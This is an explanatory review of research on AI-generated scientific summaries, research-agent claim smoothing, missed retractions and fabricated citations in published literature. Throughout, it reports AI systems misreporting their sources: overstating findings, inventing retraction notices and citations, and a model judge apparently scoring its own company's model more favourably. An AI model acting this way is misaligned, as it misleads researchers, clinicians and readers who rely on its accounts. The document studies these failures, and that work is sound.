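Scientists also generalise too far, and models learn from what scientists write. Peters, Krauss and Braganza, in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that researchers generalise mostly automatically and often don't notice when they have gone beyond their evidence, contrary to the usual view that they judge deliberately how far their sample lets them generalise. Their account is a theory based on findings from across the cognitive sciences, and it doesn't measure how often scientists overgeneralise.

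*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that about half of the prospective studies (which follow people forward in time) published in four leading medical journals in 2022 and 2023 generalised beyond the population they had studied. It found no evidence that these studies had larger or more international samples than the others, which would have been a good reason for the broader claims.

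Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models absorb the tendency to overgeneralise from their training text, as they absorb gender or political bias. Their evidence is that the overgeneralisation recurred when they repeated their requests, but any other lasting cause would have the same effect. They did not compare models trained on different kinds of writing, which would have tested the explanation directly.

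Imitating scientists also can't explain the whole gap. The specialists who summarised the 100 clinical articles for other doctors did not make significantly more generalised claims than the articles, whereas the models did. The models may have learned to make broader claims from press releases and news stories, which are also on the internet, but that is a guess.

Peters and colleagues offer a related explanation, that models find generic statements too credible. When laypeople and chatbots rated the credibility of the same generic conclusions on a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5's ratings were about a point higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were about 0.7 points higher. The researchers suggest that developers may have made their models too trusting by training them to trust scientific sources, to limit misinformation. They acknowledge that their study can't show what caused the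 ratings.

They also point out that the models may sometimes be right. DeepSeek often justified a high rating by referring to other research that most laypeople would not know. But published research leaves out many studies that found no effect, and a model may not correct for this as a trained reviewer would. Even if a broad claim is true, the cited study may not have shown it.

### Training for confident answers

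After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that raters prefer confident answers that apply widely and mark down answers that hedge or give a precise but complicated result, which would teach the model to make broad claims. They cite studies in which this training left models overconfident or less able to express uncertainty, but those studies did not examine summaries of papers.

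ChatGPT-5's stated reasons for its choices fit this idea. When Peters and colleagues asked it how to report a treatment result, one of its answers included a warning that hedging "can dilute the message". However, a model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced the answer.

Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this explanation in the lower count for ChatGPT-4.5, since the developers of a preview might not yet have finished training it to please users. But one model is weak evidence, and the explanation also has to account for Claude's low counts, because Anthropic uses human feedback too. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that later training can disrupt skills the model learned earlier. They did not test either idea.

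Peters and Chin-Yee are similarly tentative about why most models did worse when told not to introduce inaccuracies. They raise the possibility, still to be tested, that mentioning inaccuracy made the models more prone to it, much as people who try not to think of something often think of it more. It may be just as likely that the models treated the instruction as a request for a more authoritative answer.

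A model might also repeat what it learned in training instead of what the paper says. If it was trained on many articles about exercise and blood pressure, it might report their usual finding instead of the paper's. This would explain why, in Williams's test, models added unsupported claims to summaries of clinical trials even after being told to use only the trial record. But Williams did not trace the source of these claims, and a model can also produce them by misreading the record or filling a gap with something plausible. For summaries of papers, interference from training remains a reasonable suspicion.

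### Retracted papers

Journals retract a paper when they discover a serious problem after publication, such as fraud or a major mistake. A faithful summary of a retracted paper can still mislead readers if it doesn't say that the journal has withdrawn the paper.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or other concerns. The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it to assess the paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

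They then extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since their findings might still be true. One claim was "Green coffee extract reduces obesity." They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each claim was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive.

The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have learned about later retractions. Thelwall and colleagues kept papers retracted after that date in their study because users need to know a paper's status when they ask about it. That makes sense for measuring the risk to users, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

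Thelwall's follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), avoided that problem by using only the 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023 and by asking about retraction directly. It tested three models without web access, all with training data that extended past that date. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three identified 14 of the same papers, when chance alone would have produced less than one such match, so they had evidently learned about some of the retractions.

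Even when a model correctly said that a journal had retracted a paper, the details were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to "data fabrication", an accusation that does not appear in the official notice. The notice referred to the origin of the materials, the measurements and how the researchers had processed the data.

The wording of the request may have lowered the scores. Thelwall asked the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that nothing in that text indicated a retraction. They may have been following the instruction instead of drawing on what they had learned. If so, they relied on the text when their memory would have been more useful, which is the reverse of memory overriding the text.

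When the models read full articles from the eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. Some of those 55 were very convincing, though. For one mathematics article, a model invented an entire retraction notice, with a journal, a volume number and a list of works that the authors had supposedly plagiarised.

The results apply to models working offline. A chatbot with web search can look up a paper's status, but it may not do so when a user asks only for a summary.

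### Combining several papers into one claim

Each of these causes affects the summary of a single paper. Many people now use research agents instead. These are programs that use a language model to search the web, read what it finds and write a long report with citations. The report can be wrong even if it describes every paper correctly.

Suppose a report cites three trials for the sentence "Walking every day lowers blood pressure." In the first trial, pressure fell by 3 points in 12 weeks. In the second, it fell by 4 points in 12 weeks but was back to its starting level after a year. In the third, it fell among people who took no medication and stayed the same among those who did. Each trial has a result that supports the sentence, so someone checking one paper at a time could approve all three citations. Together, the trials suggest that the benefit depends on whether people take medication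 and may not last.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this problem smoothing. They define a smoothed claim as a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support it, but stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Smoothing differs from invention, in which a claim has no supporting evidence.

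To measure smoothing, they built a scoring system that uses language models at every step. One of their examples begins with a question about which of two designs is more promising for AI systems that generate images as well as text. One design turns images into tokens (small units like the ones language models use for text), and the other is based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An agent's report concluded that image tokens appeared more promising.

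A model first picks out the report's main conclusions, keeping any hedges. For each conclusion, it then searches every cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the conclusion and once for evidence that contradicts or limits it. Here, the first search found that people had preferred images from Emu3, a token-based system, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. The second found that Emu3 had scored lower on a standard test in the same paper.

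Next, the system sorts the evidence by topic, such as image quality or how well a design fits with language models, which puts the human ratings and the test score side by side. Finally, GPT-5 reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 to 5 by the smallest change that would make it faithful. A 1 means no change, a 2 means adding a caveat, and a 3 means changing something important, such as how widely the claim applies. A 4 means presenting the conclusion as much narrower or mixed, and a 5 means replacing it. The claim about image tokens scored 4 because several of the cited studies had found that Stable Diffusion's approach, or a mixture of the two, worked better.

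The score doesn't depend on counting evidence for and against. For a claim that a certain kind of reinforcement learning "will become a mainstream component" of training, the system found 61 items supporting it and 77 opposing it. The claim still scored only 2, because it didn't say the method would work everywhere or replace the alternatives.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven agents on 125 questions from four existing collections. The table shows the results for the largest collection, 65 questions about AI research. The last column gives the share of cited pages that the agent opened, rather than saw only in search results.

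| Agent | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | not available |

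QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the other five are commercial products. Results were similar on the other three collections, with Sol and Luna smoothing least and Gemini most. The test did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so it does not show how the newest models would do.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims without knowing which agent had written them. GPT-5's score was within one point of the first researcher's on 93% of the claims, but the researcher gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. The gaps between agents may also be smaller than in the table. On the 73 claims, the researcher's average was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's was 1.71 for Luna and 3.04 for Gemini. GPT-5 scored its own company's model more favorably than the researcher did and a competitor's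 less favorably. This may be a coincidence, since it comes from one researcher and 73 claims, but it is a good reason not to treat 29% and 93% as exact. Two other models that acted as judges put the agents in the same order.

### What leads agents to smooth

Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that some of the smoothed claims reported a result from one setting without its conditions, while others joined findings that nobody had tested together. For example, one report said that three techniques for making AI models more efficient would together keep very large models fast. Each technique had improved efficiency in particular settings, but none of the cited evidence came from testing all three together, and each one adds some extra work.

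The question also affects how accurately a model reports papers. Asking which of two methods is better implies that one of them is, and agents tended to pick one and leave out the evidence for the other. They also smoothed over more detail when asked for an overview of a topic, since they might generalise from one finding to the whole field.

When the researchers compared reports by the same agent, the number of documents cited made almost no difference to the amount of smoothing. Comparing different agents could suggest that more sources lead to more smoothing, because Gemini cited about 39 documents per report on the AI research questions, while Luna cited about 9.

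Luna mostly worked from short extracts in its search results, typically under 600 characters, and didn't open a single cited page for 45 of its 65 reports. The researchers therefore had Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 write their reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited. In some runs, they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. Having the full text helped only when the models also had these instructions.

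Neither change by itself helped Luna much. The share of its claims scoring 3 or more was 29% in the original reports, 26% with the instructions alone, 23% with the documents alone and 12% with both. Sonnet's share fell from 61% to 44% with the instructions alone and to 25% with both. The new reports were longer than the originals, so the models weren't avoiding smoothing by writing less.

This cause has the clearest experimental support in this section, because the researchers changed what the models read and what they asked for, then measured the difference. Their instructions also named the specific mistakes to avoid, unlike the request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

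The share of cited pages that a model opened is an imperfect measure of how much it read. QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages and still smoothed more than half its claims. When it visits a page, another model reads it and passes back only the parts that seem relevant, so the limits on a finding can be dropped before the text reaches QUEST. The low figures for the Claude models count only full pages that the agent fetched. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see how much of each page the models had already received.

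### Citations to the right page for the wrong fact

Smoothing can occur even when every citation is accurate, but many citations in agents' reports aren't. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

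The 11 commercial models did very well on the first two checks, with at least 94% of links working and at least 80% of pages on topic. On the third, their scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and most were around 50%. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is reliable.

A true claim could still fail the check. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence or didn't mention the fact, or if the judge was unsure. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though an author might have meant it to cover only the last one. If a sentence cited two pages that each supported half of it, both citations could fail. The judge was another language model, which the researchers had adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. The true error rate is therefore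 probably lower than the scores imply.

More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool uses, such as searches, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's citations passed the factual check 79% of the time at the lowest limit and 17% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think that models mix up facts when they handle material from many pages. That is plausible, but they measured only the decline in accuracy.

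This doesn't contradict the finding that citing more documents didn't increase smoothing within an agent's reports, because the studies measured different things. An agent can attach a fact to the wrong page, which fails the factual check, and still reach a conclusion that its sources as a whole support.

### Papers the tools never find

Singha Roy and colleagues judged each claim only against the documents the report cited. If an agent missed the main criticism of a theory, its report could still get a perfect score.

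*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, describes a test of how well software finds relevant papers. Schellmann's team chose four award-winning papers from the social sciences, computer science, chemistry and medicine, each of which cited between 31 and 79 works in its literature review. They asked Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus to list papers related to each one. Most of the lists contained under 6% of the works the paper had cited, and some contained none. The best result was about 50%, from Semantic Scholar on one paper.

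A low overlap doesn't prove that a list is bad, because scientists choose their references partly by habit and personal knowledge, and two experts writing about the same topic would probably cite different works. The chief executive of Consensus replied that the company wouldn't expect to outperform scientists who had written award-winning papers. Four papers are also a small sample, and the tools may have improved since August 2025.

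Other results are harder to excuse. The tools' lists overlapped little, and most tools gave a different list when the team repeated the test a few days later, sometimes adding dozens of papers. The research on a topic doesn't change that much in a few days. A journalist who used one tool once could miss critiques that another tool, or the same tool later in the week, would have found.

### What developers ask of their models

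The rules that AI companies publish for their models' behavior cover some of the same problems. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, ranks a confident correct answer above a hedged correct one, and ranks a confident wrong answer last, below giving no answer. It also tells models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model not to express more confidence than it has, and not to create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

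A smoothed claim breaks the rules about confidence because it is, by definition, stronger than the evidence. The rules about deception are harder to apply because they concern intent, and a model that saw only a short extract from a paper can't deliberately withhold a limitation it never saw. General rules about honesty also don't require a model to open the paper. When Luna received much more specific instructions but not the full documents, its average smoothing score fell only from 1.95 to 1.88.

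## How often are citations wrong, before AI and now?

Researchers cited papers carelessly long before language models existed. Some of the errors in recent papers would have happened anyway, so error counts from the past three years are meaningful only when compared with older ones.

### Copied misprints

One sign that an author hasn't looked at a cited paper is a misprint copied from someone else's citation. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, traced such misprints through the citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of its 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint. These included only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

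Seventy-eight people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. More likely, one author mistyped the page number and later authors copied the reference from a paper with the mistake. Someone working from the original paper would usually have got the number right.

Simkin and Roychowdhury turned this into an estimate of how many citing authors had read the paper. Each of the 45 misprints needed one person to make it first. The other 151 authors repeated an existing misprint, which suggests that they copied it. The researchers gave the first 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had read the original. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, then the share of readers, R, is:

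R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This is probably too high, because some of the 45 may also have copied the reference and added a new misprint. To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how a reference spreads. In their model, each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R, the author reads the original and takes the reference from there. Otherwise the author copies the reference, along with any misprint in it. In both cases, the author introduces a new misprint with a small probability, M.

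After N citations, there should be about N × M distinct misprints, so M is roughly D / N. Faulty references come either from new misprints or from authors who make no new mistake but copy an old one. Once the share of faulty references, T / N, has settled down, these two sources together must equal that share:

T / N = M + (1 − R) × (1 − M) × T / N

Putting D / N in place of M and solving for R gives:

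R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

If the share has not stabilized and the first citation was correct, the estimate falls to 0.17. The paper's headline figure, that only about 20% of citing authors read the original, is a rounded summary of all three results.

The simple ratio of distinct to total misprints also has a minimum above zero. In the model, if nobody had read the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, its 4,300 citations would still have a ratio of about 0.12, or one distinct misprint for every eight in total. This minimum falls as citations accumulate, so Simkin and Roychowdhury warn that the ratio can make famous papers look less read than they are.

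The 20% estimate assumes that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury define a reader generously, as anyone who at least consulted the original or a trusted database when compiling the reference list. This counts an author who downloads a correct reference and never opens the paper, but not one who studied the paper years ago and takes the reference from a colleague's list. They argue that the second case is rare because copying from a list took as much effort as copying from the original before the internet, and because anyone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the fault.

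That is convincing for someone new to the paper, but less so for an expert who has cited a classic many times. The expert may well reuse the reference from their own previous article, repeating any misprint in it without copying from anyone else.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's argument against coincidence also contains a slip. They put the chance of two people making the same misprint in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. But if only one digit is wrong, there are just 36 possible misprints, nine for each digit, so some of the repeats among the 196 could be coincidences. Coincidence is very unlikely to have produced the same misprint 78 times, so copying must explain much of the pattern, but 151 copiers is probably an overestimate.

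Other researchers have reached very different figures. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury compare their result with two earlier studies of copying. One examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had got wrong, and estimated that 23% of the citations were copied. The other estimated 86%, but based on only seven papers, six of which were counted as copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury think 23% is too low because the estimate assumes that people copied only from the book. These studies are good evidence that authors often copy references, but none measures how many scientists read what they cite.

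### One quotation in six

A copied reference can still support the sentence that cites it, so measuring how often citing sentences are wrong requires comparing them with the cited works. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that made this comparison in medicine and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. In their 2025 update, Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated an error rate of 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

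Major errors, in which the source usually doesn't support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. Minor errors, such as a slightly wrong rate, made up 7.8%. In 5.3% of quotations, authors credited a finding to a work that was itself citing someone else, such as a review article. These figures don't add up to 16.9% because not every study measured every kind of error.

The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in how the rate is calculated. Many studies reported how many references they had checked but not how many quotations. Authors cite the same work 1.56 times per paper on average, so there are more quotations than references. The new review estimates the number of quotations for those studies, which makes the denominator larger and the error rate lower. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. They found no sign that the rate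 had changed since the 1980s.

A medical paper with 30 references would contain about 47 quotations, at the average of 1.56 per reference. At the error rates in the review, about eight of them would contain an error, and nearly four of those errors would be major.

Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of that variation comes from judgement, because there is no agreed test for a quotation error, although independent checkers mostly agreed in the seven studies that reported this. Baethge and Jergas think their figure is more likely too low than too high, because many of the studies recorded only the first error in each quotation. The journal's prestige made little difference to accuracy.

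Authors can misquote a source they have read. They may misread it, or rewrite a sentence during revision and leave the old reference in place. A wrong quotation also doesn't by itself invalidate the paper that contains it. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance and 5% to be negligible.

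The quotations in the review date from 1984 to 2022, so hardly any can have come from a chatbot. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last "largely unafflicted by AI".

### The *Lancet* audit

References to works that don't exist are also older than ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Aaron Tay (2025) investigated one that looked like a chatbot's invention and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work from other papers' reference lists alone, so an invented title can get its own entry, which later authors may find and cite.

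Such references have become much more common. In May 2026, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published an audit of about 2.5 million papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. The papers had appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 and came from the freely reusable part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Of their 125.6 million references, the team checked only the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a paper's record in the main index of biomedical research (HealthDay, 2026).

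The typical fake in this set combined an invented title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Such a search can miss real papers when the citing author has shortened the title, so the team used AI to tell these papers from fabricated ones.

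The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of references as 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits, the kind of slip that Simkin and Roychowdhury tracked.

The rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. It began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch counts papers with at least one fabricated reference, which were one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The last figure is about 36 papers per 10,000, lower than the 56.9 references because some papers contain several fakes. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and Topaz told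 Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked what an AI tool gave them.

At the time of the team's February 2026 audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because doctors' guidelines often rely on reviews.

### Is AI the cause?

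The timing points to language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Topaz's team argues that this delay is why text written with AI did not reach the archive in large numbers until mid-2024.

Publication delay can explain only part of the gap, because a paper submitted in January 2023 would normally have appeared by that summer, a year before the steep rise. Authors must also have taken a while to start using chatbots for references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found the steepest rise at the same point and suggest that it followed the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants, which supply citations automatically. People had been using the earlier chatbots mostly to improve their prose.

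The *Lancet* team could not establish the cause. It mentions changes in indexing and the growth of paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell places on the author list. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references, which suggests a paper mill. These explanations overlap, since paper mills can also use chatbots.

Zhao and colleagues have better evidence on the cause. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review) and a sample of PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. Some genuine works fail such a search because they are obscure or because the citing author mistyped the title, so the researchers measured the failure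 rate before language models were widely used and counted only later failures above that rate. The method can estimate how many references are fabricated, but it can't identify which ones.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. On arXiv, the rate was higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of those signs. Careless authors may simply be more likely to use AI, but their carelessness would still have to have begun producing far more nonexistent references just as the tools arrived.

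The two studies' figures differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Their estimated rate of fabrication per reference is roughly 20 times the audit's rate for late 2025.

The audit's use of PubMed identifiers probably explains much of this. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so a fake reference could enter the audit only if an author, a publisher or a program had attached another paper's identifier to it. The other fake references were in the 23% that the team left out. Practical Neurology also notes that the team checked how many of its flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high, because the excess would include any increase in citations of genuine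 works that the databases don't cover.

Peer review catches few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

### Beyond biomedicine

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, written for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examined a random sample of more than 4,000 articles, book chapters and conference papers from every field that five large publishers had released in 2025. They worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software scored each publication on the number of serious problems in its references and how much those problems resembled the mistakes that AI makes.

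The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65, at least one reference seemed to point to a work that did not exist. In 22, the suspicious references turned out to be genuine. The journalists could not settle the remaining 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Naddaf and Quill call this a rough estimate. It may well be too low, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, and large publishers can afford more checks than small ones. But the sample took equal numbers from each of the five publishers, so it doesn't represent the literature as a whole.

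Publishers stop some fake references before publication. According to Grounded AI, its software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

Hallucinated citations also appear in AI research. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 hallucinated citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts the number of affected papers at 51, and Fortune (2026) at 53 or more.

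When Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from the same conference, about a third were not wholly made up. An author may have read a real paper and then asked a chatbot to tidy the bibliography. Naddaf and Quill describe how the chatbot can then rephrase a title or change an identifier without the author noticing. Such errors are a nuisance for readers, but they are weak evidence of poor scholarship. Citing a wholly invented work is much worse, because nobody can have read it. A count that combines the two can't show how often authors cite papers they have never seen.

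The definitions therefore matter when comparing the figures for 2025:

| Papers from 2025 | What counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit | Title missing from four databases, with a PubMed identifier attached | 0.2% |
| NeurIPS papers in the scan by Shmatko and colleagues | Citations that GPTZero confirmed as hallucinated, including partly real ones | 1.1% |
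| Publications from five publishers, checked by Naddaf and Quill | Work seemingly nonexistent after a manual search | At least 1.6% |
| Papers at three computer-science conferences | Potentially hallucinated citation | 2.6% |

The last row comes from an analysis that Naddaf and Quill cite, in which the 2024 figure was about 0.3%. Computer scientists adopted language models early, so we would expect a higher rate in their field if AI is responsible.

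### A disease that does not exist

A reference can also lead to a document that exists but is worthless. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to find out whether chatbots would absorb it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they published two blog posts and put two fake studies on a preprint server. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* that the results section of the fake research contained the words "this entire paper is made up".

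Chatbots later described bixonimania to users as a real illness. Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake preprints as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light.

This is one case, so it can't show how often this happens, and the reports don't establish whether the three researchers found the preprints through a chatbot. But it is hard to believe that they read what they cited, because anyone who read as far as the results would have known not to cite them. None of the audits would have counted the reference as fabricated, because the preprints existed, with real titles and working links.

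### Are fabricated references disappearing?

By late November 2026, Retraction Watch had suggested in a *Weekend reads* headline (2026) that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". There is good evidence that the newest models invent far fewer of them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and could not find 55% of the works it cited. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. Turner (2026), in a post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing that the best models invent no citations or almost none.

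Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, along with 21 of the other 49 claims about language models that they retested. They count a claim as expired when the trend across models falls to a fifth or less of the original effect. For a rate of 55%, that means 11% or below, so the label can apply even though some models still invent references, as they note.

A harder test gave much worse results. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. The five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got only 31.8% correct in every detail. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong,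 usually the first author was correct and the rest were invented.

The two studies set different tasks. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite well-known papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular gap, and in 50 of their 69 passages, the gap was where the published paper had contained a fabricated reference. For some of those gaps, a suitable paper may be hard to find or may not exist. Topaz and colleagues' newest model also dated from May 2026, before the models that did best in Queen and Zou's study.

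Some models can now decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses because it could not give reliable details, which is much better than inventing one. Its fabrication rate of 10.2% was the lowest of the 26 models, but that is a share of all responses, including refusals. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated.

Progress has not been steady either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so a lower rate of invented citations doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them in each document.

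None of this shows what has happened in published papers. The *Lancet* audit stops in February 2026. With a publication delay of 100 to 200 days, most papers written with the models of autumn 2026 will not appear until 2027. The fake citations already in print will stay there unless publishers remove them.

### Real papers, wrong claims

Even if every fabricated reference disappeared, most citation errors would remain. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated, about a thirtieth of the 8.0% of quotations that contained a major error before AI. The denominators differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit the "tip of the iceberg" and is more worried about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or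 incomplete without being wholly invented.

Where an older model might have invented a paper to support a sentence, a better one may search the web and cite a real paper on the right subject, whether or not that paper supports the sentence. Onweller and colleagues saw a version of this in commercial research agents. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers their models named supported the passages.

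Readers may also become less careful as obvious errors disappear. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that, with AI tools in general, people see less reason to check the output the more often it is right.

Nobody yet knows whether AI has made quotation errors more or less common. Baethge and Jergas's figures stop at 2022, and the later audits checked whether the cited works existed, not whether they supported the sentences citing them. Finding out would mean repeating the older studies on papers from 2023 onwards, with people checking each quotation against its source.

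## Can software or a quick check catch a wrong citation?

Comparing quotations with their sources by hand is slow, so several groups of researchers have tried to automate it. This involves looking up whether a cited work exists and reading it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

A citation can point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a language model that named the magnetic order of various materials from memory and cited papers for its answers. Of its 122 citations to real papers with an abstract, 21 (17%) were to papers whose abstracts contradicted the claim. A lookup would have accepted all 21 because the papers exist. When the model could search first, the share fell to 5%.

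A neat citation is also weak evidence of where a model got its information. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

### Looking up the reference

Even looking up a reference is harder than it sounds. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 that were fabricated or had serious mistakes in their details.

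| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

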